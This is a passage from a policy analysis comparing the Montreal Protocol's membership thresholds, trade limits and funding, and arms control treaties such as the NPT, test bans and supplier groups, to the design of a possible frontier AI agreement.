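| Latest count | 197 | Practically all |

The ozone treaty's first 29 members were fewer than a fifth of the world's states but used more than four-fifths of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The next 41 members raised the share of use covered by about ten percentage points. A count of members would have made the treaty look weaker in its first year than it was.

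The duties became stricter as the membership grew. The 1987 text required members to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. In London in 1990, members agreed to end it by 2000.

They could do this quickly because, if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, provided the states in that majority account for at least half of the members' consumption. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding new chemicals takes longer because members have to ratify an amendment. When the London Amendment took effect in August 1992, only 30 of the 82 member states had ratified it.

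### A threshold that no single consumer could block

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) set two main conditions for entry into force. At least eleven states had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The EEC's own ratification did not count in addition to those of its twelve members. The treaty also could not take effect before 1 January 1989 or before its parent agreement, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, was in force.

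UNEP's 1991 figures show who could meet the consumption condition.

| Consumer | Tonnes in 1986 | Share of world consumption |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 330,094 | 28.2% |
| EEC | 317,890 | 27.1% |
| Japan | 132,320 | 11.3% |
| Soviet Union | 126,884 | 10.8% |
| All others | 264,788 | 22.6% |

On revised figures, the United States, the EEC and Japan together had 66.6 per cent, about 1,000 tonnes short of two-thirds. Almost any other industrial country could have made up the difference. UNEP used a lower world total, 1,140,000 tonnes, when it applied the threshold. The three would have met the threshold on that total if their own tonnages were the same as in the revised figures.

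A group with more than a third of world consumption could block the treaty, because the rest of the world would have less than two-thirds.

| Who stays out | Share left among all other states | Could the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.8% | Yes |
| EEC | 72.9% | Yes |
| Japan and the Soviet Union | 77.9% | Yes |
| EEC and the Soviet Union | 62.0% | No |
| EEC and Japan | 61.6% | No |
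| United States and the Soviet Union | 61.0% | No |
| United States and Japan | 60.5% | No |
| United States and EEC | 44.7% | No |

No single consumer could block the treaty alone, but either of the two largest could do so with one other major consumer. The treaty would also have been hard to bring into force without the United States in practice, because nearly every other consumer would have had to ratify it.

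It mattered a great deal that the treaty's threshold measured consumption rather than production. British industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the UK Parliament, put 1986 production of the main CFCs at 440,000 tonnes in the EEC, 300,000 in the United States and 290,000 elsewhere. The EEC made about 43 per cent of the world's supply. If the threshold had been two-thirds of production, the EEC, which was the more reluctant of the two big producers, could have blocked the treaty alone.

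The ratification dates show that the consumption condition, not the number of states, determined when the treaty could start. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. The number of ratifications passed eleven on 17 October. When the Soviet Union joined on 10 November, the 16 member states accounted for only about 55 per cent of consumption, on UNEP's figures. The treaty met the consumption condition on 16 December, when the EEC and seven of its members joined.

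The Vienna Convention, which mainly provides for sharing research and data, needed ratification by any 20 states to take effect. Uganda was the twentieth. Under a similar rule, the Montreal Protocol could have taken effect without any of the four largest consumers of the substances it controls.

### Closing the market to outsiders

The treaty required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of it taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members. They had to discourage exports of the relevant technology and refuse new subsidies, aid or credit for equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

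The treaty also penalized exports to non-members, though less obviously, through the way it calculates consumption. It defines a state's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so a member that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would have 100 tonnes counted against its limit instead of 70. From the same date, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members at all.

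A non-member could escape the import bans if the members found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to prove it. The bans therefore penalized states for continuing to use the chemicals, not simply for refusing to sign, which makes them easier to defend than a general tariff on non-members.

Barrett considers these trade limits the treaty's main incentive to join. They reduced leakage, because a factory that moved to a non-member would lose its customers in member states. They also became stronger as more states joined, because the market open to outsiders shrank. Members had good reason to enforce them, because doing so protected their own manufacturers.

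Barrett also writes that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. This is broadly right about the outcome but understates what governments did. In UNEP's 1992 report, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States describe import bans already in their laws or regulations. The threat was believable partly because importers could see those rules in force.

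Some of the trade measures were much harder to carry out than others. New Zealand told UNEP that it had found no effective way to discourage technology exports. The 1987 text provided for a possible ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. According to Barrett, experts concluded that such a ban was not feasible, and members never adopted it.

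### Ten extra years, and money

Developing countries had used little of the chemicals and did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The treaty let a developing member delay each limit by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The member had to stay below that level during the delay.

The delay allowed consumption to grow. UNEP found that between 1986 and 1990, use of the chemicals rose by 50 per cent among developing members that had reported complete data and fell by 33 per cent among industrial members outside the EEC. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* put the rise in CFC use among developing members at only about 7,400 tonnes, or 2 per cent of the reduction in industrial countries, but that figure left out India and China, which had only just joined.

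The developing countries still outside the treaty in May 1991, including India and China, had accounted for only 6.4 per cent of world consumption in 1986. That share was a poor guide to how much they could use later. India and China had roughly 1.8 billion people in the mid-1980s. At 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have consumed about 540,000 tonnes a year, nearly half the 1986 world total. At the American rate of about 1.4 kilograms, they would have consumed about 2.5 million tonnes, more than twice that total.

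The trade limits were also a weaker threat to India and China than to most countries. A small country that imports its refrigerators needs access to foreign markets, but these two could make the chemicals themselves and sell them to their own vast populations. This made payment the better way to bring them in.

The payments came through the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in London in 1990. The fund pays developing members' costs of complying, and rich countries contribute to it according to the scale used for the UN budget. According to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, or roughly $140 million a year.

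China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Hansard's *Montreal Protocol*, from early 1992, lists China among only 15 countries that had ratified the London Amendment, which provided for the fund. The timing suggests that money mattered but doesn't prove it, because both countries also faced the trade limits and the cost of replacing CFCs was falling.

### The dispute over what made it work

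Barrett accepts that the ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation, but argues that the treaty's design made a large difference and that success looks easy only in hindsight. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more credit to diplomacy. He emphasises American leadership, UNEP's mediation, close contact between scientists and officials, and a text that governments could revise as the evidence improved.

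Sunstein's explanation is national self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the President's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ozone depletion would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. In its 1988 analysis, the EPA put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion in 1985 dollars, 170 times its costs of about $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

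On those figures, the United States' own cuts were worthwhile even without a treaty. Benedick gives this view some support by describing the Council's cost–benefit study as a "major break" in the dispute within the Reagan administration. The exact ratio is less reliable than the conclusion because it depends on the value given to lives saved over nearly two centuries. A lower value for distant benefits would reduce the ratio sharply, but even a much lower ratio would have left the benefits far above the costs. In a response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questioned the reliability of cost–benefit analysis and argued that governments also act for other reasons.

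Industry interests also fit Sunstein's account. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, which cut American production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95 per cent. In 1983 it began asking other countries to do the same, at almost no further cost to itself. Britain, whose government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries, was among the main opponents.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had told the Senate that the theory of ozone damage was "purely speculative", but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks public relations and progress on substitutes both influenced the change. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies expected to profit from selling replacements. Some European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

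DuPont also warned that an agreement needed as many members as possible, because production would otherwise move to states outside it. A company hoping to sell a more expensive replacement needs governments to close the market for the old product, and the trade limits Barrett describes did that. This makes the two explanations more compatible than they first appear.

The order in which states joined helps to separate these explanations. Nearly all the large industrial consumers had joined by the end of 1988, before the first import ban applied. Self-interest explains this group well, although some members might have hesitated without the promise of trade limits. It explains much less well why more than 100 other states followed. The closing of foreign markets, the ten-year delay and the fund are more convincing reasons. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed, because they all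 arrived within a few years, along with cheaper substitutes. Governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989 already noted the "extensive and rapid" development of substitutes, according to UNEP's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989).

### A breach with every state inside

By 2009 every UN member had joined the treaty, and members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of the gas had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since about 2012.

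The evidence came from air samples. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily, but the decline slowed by about half. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres widened at the same time, which pointed to a source in the north. Other pollutants in the same air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

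In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, and computer models of the winds, to narrow down where the CFC-11 was coming from. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other possible sources. Foam manufacturers had a motive to use CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

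Members' own reports had not revealed any of this. Reporting had been weak from the beginning. In 1992, UNEP had complete data for 1986, 1989 and 1990 from only 27 of the 83 members. Independent measurement made up for the gap. Scientists exposed the emissions, China acted against illegal producers, and later studies found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

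Universal membership did not prevent cheating, but it helped other governments respond. China had accepted the ban and was taking part in the treaty's meetings, so they could demand an explanation for a broken promise.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Some writers want to use the treaty's incentives for other technologies. Josephine Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI treaty should copy its trade measures through conditions on market access or links to legal liability. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) makes a similar case for combining rewards and penalties against cyber threats. Others doubt that the model transfers well even to climate change, the problem most like ozone depletion, and their reasons are relevant to AI too. Jehn (2026) argues that the treaty's lessons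 are not straightforward to apply to climate change, and Sunstein stresses that American costs and benefits looked completely different for the two problems.

**Number of producers.** Ten members, counting the EEC as one, made 99 per cent of the CFCs and halons in UNEP's 1990 production data, while frontier AI developers are concentrated in two countries. The smaller number makes AI look more manageable, but the distribution is also more lopsided. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so it could meet by itself the two-thirds threshold that required broad agreement on ozone, and no AI treaty with that threshold could start without it. China could not block or delay such a treaty by staying out.

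Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, and the companies that sold CFCs could sell the chemicals that replaced them. A treaty that stopped frontier AI development would offer companies no replacement product, and a government that wants the most capable system available would have no comparable substitute. The ozone treaty is a better comparison for a treaty that only requires safety testing, because developers could still sell their models afterwards. If a testing rule burdened its competitors more, a company with cheap and reliable testing methods might even welcome it, as DuPont came to welcome limits on CFCs.

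**Measurability.** The ozone treaty has a common unit. Each chemical has a weight for the damage it does, so that a tonne of one halon counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11, and a state's total is:

calculated level = the sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its weight)

AI has no agreed unit of this kind, because computing power is only a rough proxy for capability. Schwab favours binding capability thresholds but concedes that rapid progress makes them hard to set.

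A breach of an AI agreement would also be much harder to detect from outside the country. CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades, so a station in South Korea can help expose a factory in China. A training run leaves no such trace, and although satellite images can show a large data centre and help estimate its power use, they can't show whether the chips are training a prohibited model or running permitted ones. Even the ozone network took about five years to expose the CFC-11 emissions, and an AI agreement could not survive such a delay when rivals are only months apart.

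**Private gain from breaking the rule.** The Chinese foam makers' cheating saved them some money on an ingredient and did limited harm. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were about 1 per cent of world consumption in 1986, and the damage builds up gradually. Secretly breaking an AI agreement could bring a far larger gain, and a single dangerous system could cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent. Payments on the scale of the Multilateral Fund would offset little of that gain.

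In Sunstein's account, American officials came to believe that cutting CFCs would benefit their country even if no other country did so. The current US administration does not believe this about holding back its own AI developers.

Among AI inputs, advanced chips are the closest match to the goods covered by the ozone treaty's trade limits, because they are physical and customs officers can stop them at a border. Models are much harder to control, because anyone with a copy of the weights can send it abroad without going through customs. The difficulty New Zealand had with technology exports would be far worse for software.

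Import bans on AI products would run into the problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell by examining a medicine, an engine design or accounting software whether an untested model helped produce it. A ban could work for direct access to a model, where the seller and the product are known, but most of the economic value of AI may lie in goods and services that show no sign of whether a model was used.

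## What arms control shows about which states must join

Frontier AI is closer to arms control than to ozone protection in that the states that would have to hold back are military rivals, and each wants the capability that an agreement would limit. Governments have tried many membership rules for arms control agreements. Some treaties took effect with two states and some once any 40 or 50 had joined, while one from 1996 is still not in force because it requires all 44 states on a list to join.

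| Agreement | What it limits | What it needed to start | Capable states outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | All five signatories | Germany, which another treaty restricted | In force 1923–1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | Three named states | France, China | In force since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | Three named states and 40 others | France and China until 1992; India, Israel, Pakistan | In force since 1970 |
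| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear exports | No treaty; seven states began it | Pakistan, among others | Active, 48 members |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missile exports | No treaty; seven states began it | China, North Korea | Active, 35 members |
| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Two states | China | In force 1988–2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear test explosions | 44 named states | Nine of the 44, including the United States, Russia and China | Never in force |
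| Landmine convention | Anti-personnel mines | Any 40 states | United States, Russia, China, India | In force since 1999 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Two states | China | In force 2011–2026 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | All nuclear weapons | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states | In force since 2021 |

These cases support three lessons for AI agreements: the capable states have to join, a rule that names them as required members gives each of them a veto, and an agreement among today's capable states can fail when another state catches up. All three lessons have exceptions, which are equally useful.

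### Whether the capable states have to be in

In 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed to limit battleships, the most powerful weapons of the time. The treaty capped the battleships each could build as replacements at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). These ceilings give an effective number of capable states of 4.1, compared with just under 2 for AI computing power. The naval treaty therefore had to satisfy more governments of similar strength than a frontier AI agreement would.

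The five members could not let their shipyards build a foreign warship that exceeded the treaty's limits on size and guns, and they had to tell each other about any foreign order. They also promised not to sell or give their own warships to another navy. A country that had not joined and could not build battleships itself therefore had no easy way around the treaty.

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the Washington Naval Treaty suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. But it limited only the size and guns of cruisers, not their number, and navies began to compete in cruisers instead. Even if every capable state joins a treaty, they can still compete in whatever it doesn't limit.

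The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that an arms control agreement does not need every capable state to join. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 governments signed within a few months of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, according to the reference article *Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, but France and China refused. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

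The treaty still ended most of the fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation puts the total explosive yield of all atmospheric tests at about 440 megatons, of which France and China account for about 31, or 7 per cent. Each state's tests add to the total fallout, so stopping the largest testers helped a great deal even though France and China continued.

The treaty, with the same members, failed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China exploded its first device a year after the treaty took effect. The treaty also did little to slow the superpowers' arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

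AI harms differ in the same way: ordinary fraud adds up, while one outsider could cause a catastrophe alone.

### Bans without the main holders

The landmine convention and the nuclear ban treaty take the opposite approach to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which was an agreement among the major naval powers. Most members of these two treaties never had many of the banned weapons, and supporters hope that a widely shared norm will change how the main holders behave.

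The landmine convention has the better record. It opened for signature in 1997 and gained more than 160 members. The number of countries making anti-personnel mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) that the norm against these mines also constrained states outside the treaty, including the United States, which has used almost none since 1991.

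The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so this part of American restraint can't be an effect of the treaty. The same public campaign probably influenced both the American policy and the treaty. The mines were also of limited value to the American military, which had many alternatives, so it lost little by giving them up.

Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, which suggests that the norm does little to restrain a non-member that finds the weapon useful. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the convention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention. Wide membership elsewhere did not reassure them, because Russia, the one neighbour they feared, had never joined.

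Evidence that the nuclear ban treaty has influenced non-members is much weaker. Over 70 states have joined, and some banks and pension funds have cited it when refusing to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of it, and the Swedish institute SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads when the treaty took effect to about 600 four years later. Five years is a short time to judge a norm. Still, these two treaties suggest that states respond to outside disapproval of a weapon they hold mainly when it matters little to them, and no government with frontier AI developers regards frontier AI as unimportant.

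### Named states and their vetoes

A treaty can avoid starting without the necessary states by naming those that must ratify it first. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, as reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), took effect once its three "Original Parties" had ratified it. Any other state could join, but none could delay its entry into force. The three had agreed on the text among themselves and ratified it within 66 days of signing.

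The three Original Parties can also veto amendments, which need a majority of all members, including all three of them. In 1991, a large group of members used their right to call a conference and proposed extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and the United Kingdom opposed the change, so it could not pass, no matter how many other states voted for it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses the same idea with a much longer list. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. These states were chosen because they had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. By 2025 about 178 states had ratified the treaty, but only 35 of the 44 had. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification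 in 2023.

A long list is likely to fail even when each state is very likely to ratify. Suppose every named state has an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying. The chance that all of them do is:

- 90 per cent for two states
- 86 per cent for three
- 10 per cent for 44

In practice, states' decisions to ratify are not independent, which makes matters worse here. Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India, and several governments can point to the United States as a reason to wait. A state may also resent being on the list. India had said it would not sign, objected to a rule that put pressure on it to do so, and blocked the text in the Geneva negotiations, so the treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead.

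The nuclear test ban treaty may have done some good without taking effect. Its organisation already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and North Korea was the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. But the evidence that the treaty reduced testing is weak. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed, and both had learned enough from earlier tests to maintain their weapons without new ones.

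The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how a treaty can require some capable states to join without giving all of them a veto. It needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, the same three governments as the 1963 test ban, plus any 40 other states. It could therefore take effect in 1970 without France and China, which both joined in 1992. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, it still counted them among its five official nuclear-weapon states, because it limited that group to states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967.

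France and China could join the NPT later because its main aim was to stop states without nuclear weapons from getting them. States that already had them could keep them while working towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina's complaint that this was "the disarmament of the disarmed". Under a similar AI agreement, other states would agree not to build frontier systems while American and Chinese companies carried on. That might prevent a third country from building them, but it would barely change the risk of an accident in the United States or China.

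### When another state catches up

An agreement can leave out a state only if something else keeps that state from causing the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it would be enough for outsiders to be sufficiently cautious, behind in AI development, deterred or otherwise blocked. Being behind is the least durable of these conditions, because a state can catch up without anyone changing a policy.

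The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700. China was not a party and built many such missiles. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party.

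The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. The missiles of China, which was not a party, were part of the reason, but the official reason was that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty prohibited. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for such treaties, noted criticism that Washington had not followed up a Russian offer of inspections. The treaty might therefore have collapsed even without China's missiles, or survived their growth if Russia had complied. It lasted three decades while China's arsenal grew, but a frontier AI agreement could hardly expect to last that long when the leading outsider may be only months behind.

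New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions (CSBA, *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*), although some American experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on other weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. As the treaty's expiry approached, Russia offered to observe them for one more year.

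*Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) urged Washington in January 2026 to accept the offer, add verification, and open talks with Russia and China. The Quincy Institute, which published the brief and generally favours military restraint, warned of a three-way arms race that would also tempt other states to arm. The treaty expired on 5 February with no successor. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and American officials argued that it would have to include China.

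China had long refused such talks because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Petrovics suggests capping certain warheads and delivery systems at equal levels. This answers China's objection to a permanently lower rank, but if the cap were 1,550 deployed warheads, as in New START, China could more than double its entire arsenal and still comply. A cap near China's present level would require very deep cuts by the United States and Russia. The longer negotiators wait for an outsider to catch up, the more weapons they will have to accept as a starting point.

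The Washington Naval Treaty is the clearest example of an agreement ended by a member rather than an outsider. Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted a lower ceiling in 1922 because the United States would have to shrink its fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Later Japanese leaders regarded the ratio as a humiliation and a threat. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to end it, according to the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for all five members.

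That exit rule protected the other members from being bound while Japan built freely. Two years gave them time to prepare, since a battleship took longer than that to complete. But no exit rule would have kept Japan satisfied with three-fifths of the American ceiling. Fixed ratios are fragile even when every capable state has joined, because members' shares of capability can shift as much as an outsider's.

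### Groups that control supply

Another way to handle states that might catch up is to deny them what they need. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporters then began to meet in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on export rules and carry them out through their own laws.

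France took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group although it was then outside the NPT. The group needed the states that sold reactors and fuel technology, whatever treaties they had joined, so NPT membership would have been a poor guide to whom to invite.

In 1987 the G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts for making them. American pressure, backed by the regime, helped to end Argentina's Condor II missile project in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union was not a founder, and Russia joined only in 1995.

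Both groups had trouble with suppliers outside them. Pakistan's nuclear programme used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company and parts bought from firms in several member states. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea, which belongs to neither group, sold missiles to several countries. The controls made weapons slower and more expensive to get, but each state that got them could become a new supplier.

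The groups responded by admitting more members, including some of the new suppliers. But both groups decide by consensus, so each new member could also block decisions. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since opposed India's admission.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands resemble the early nuclear exporters because Chinese companies can't easily replace the chip-making technology these three countries restrict. Experience with the nuclear and missile groups suggests that such a group can start small and work quickly, and that it is better at delaying the spread of a technology than at preventing it permanently. Its membership has to change as the market for the technology changes.

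### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of the bomb

The NPT is the most successful arms treaty by number of members, at about 190. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no state has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea. The record is consistent with the treaty working, but also with states staying out of it if they want nuclear weapons.

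Researchers have struggled to separate the two explanations. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies. In six of them, NPT membership was associated with less proliferation. The results of the other seven were mixed or showed no significant relationship.

As with AI agreements, the treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. One government may sign because it never wanted nuclear weapons, while another wants them but gives in to pressure from its allies. In a third country, new leaders may regret that their predecessors signed but stay in because leaving would expose their plans. All three countries appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, although the treaty restrained only the last two.

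Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each year, they estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and matched members with similar non-members. Using a regression on the matched sample, they estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

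That is about 67 cases of pursuit per thousand country-years outside the treaty and 11 inside it. If the matching worked, membership reduced pursuit by more than four-fifths. But matching can use only what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't. Researchers also can't be sure when secret programmes began and ended. Because so few states have built the bomb, recoding a handful of cases can change the results.

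CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, because unobserved differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but it thinks the question may never have a definite answer. The study is good evidence that membership restrained some of the states that joined, but it doesn't show that membership would have restrained India, Israel or Pakistan. The states most like those three are the ones that matter for an AI agreement.

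Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the superpowers more of the credit. They combine two older explanations. In one, the treaty is a bargain that most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel in which the powerful keep others out. They argue that the treaty needs both voluntary compliance and coercion, because coercing a few determined states is practical for the superpowers only if most of the rest comply by choice.

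Suppose, for example, that 20 states could build a bomb, and each of the two superpowers gains 20 if none of them succeeds. Together, the superpowers lose 3 for each state they stop by force or pressure. If 16 states comply voluntarily, the superpowers lose 12 by coercing the other four, or 6 each, which is clearly worthwhile. If they have to coerce all 20, they lose 60, which is more than the 40 they gain between them.

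The superpowers also have to act together, because if only one restrained its allies, the other's allies could arm and gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that France caused within NATO, and China caused for the Soviet Union, as newly nuclear allies. They support the argument with negotiating records and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

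In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), historians and political scientists mostly found the article persuasive. Leopoldo Nuti disagreed about the cause, arguing that the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union had gained the ability to strike the United States and because Moscow worried above all about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Both accounts make joint enforcement important. If allies' behaviour led the superpowers to cooperate, Washington and Beijing might do the same once other countries built frontier AI. But if the cause was mutual vulnerability, they would first have to believe that AI development endangered them both.

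Julia Macdonald asked in the same forum whether China would want to work with the United States to enforce the rules, as the Soviet Union had. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American policy against proliferation is becoming less effective because of a less favourable balance of power, political polarisation at home and reduced legitimacy abroad. A treaty can thus lose the enforcement that kept a few of its members in it, even if no member leaves.

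### Why inspection can reveal too much

Even when the necessary states are willing to limit their weapons, they may be unable to agree on how to verify compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own side in a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the secret effort has a probability λ of succeeding, and if it hasn't yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, and G is how much better off the cheat is newly armed than punished. S is what the two states together save by keeping their deal, and the watcher can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for delay, the deal can deter cheating if:

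S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, since the watcher withdraws it whether it detects the cheating or the cheating succeeds. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. With S = 10, λ = 0.2, k = 1 and G = 20, the watcher needs a detection probability of at least 12.5 per cent. If the new weapon is twice as valuable (G = 40), the required probability rises to 62.5 per cent.

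There is also a limit to how much the inspected state can safely reveal. Suppose inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also show the watcher how to win a war with little loss. At G = 20, any detection rate from 12.5 to 50 per cent will support a deal. At G = 40, no rate will support one, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Without this danger, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is, because the inspected state can reveal more until the other is satisfied. Mistrust alone therefore can't explain why rivals fail to agree.

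Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections that could have shown this. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

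The naval treaty avoided the problem because it didn't need inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Army and air force limits would have required inspections, since factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few supplies it had.

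Technology and careful treaty design can change whether arms control talks succeed. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave each side continuous access to a single missile production site. At the Soviet site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without seeing the design of permitted ones.

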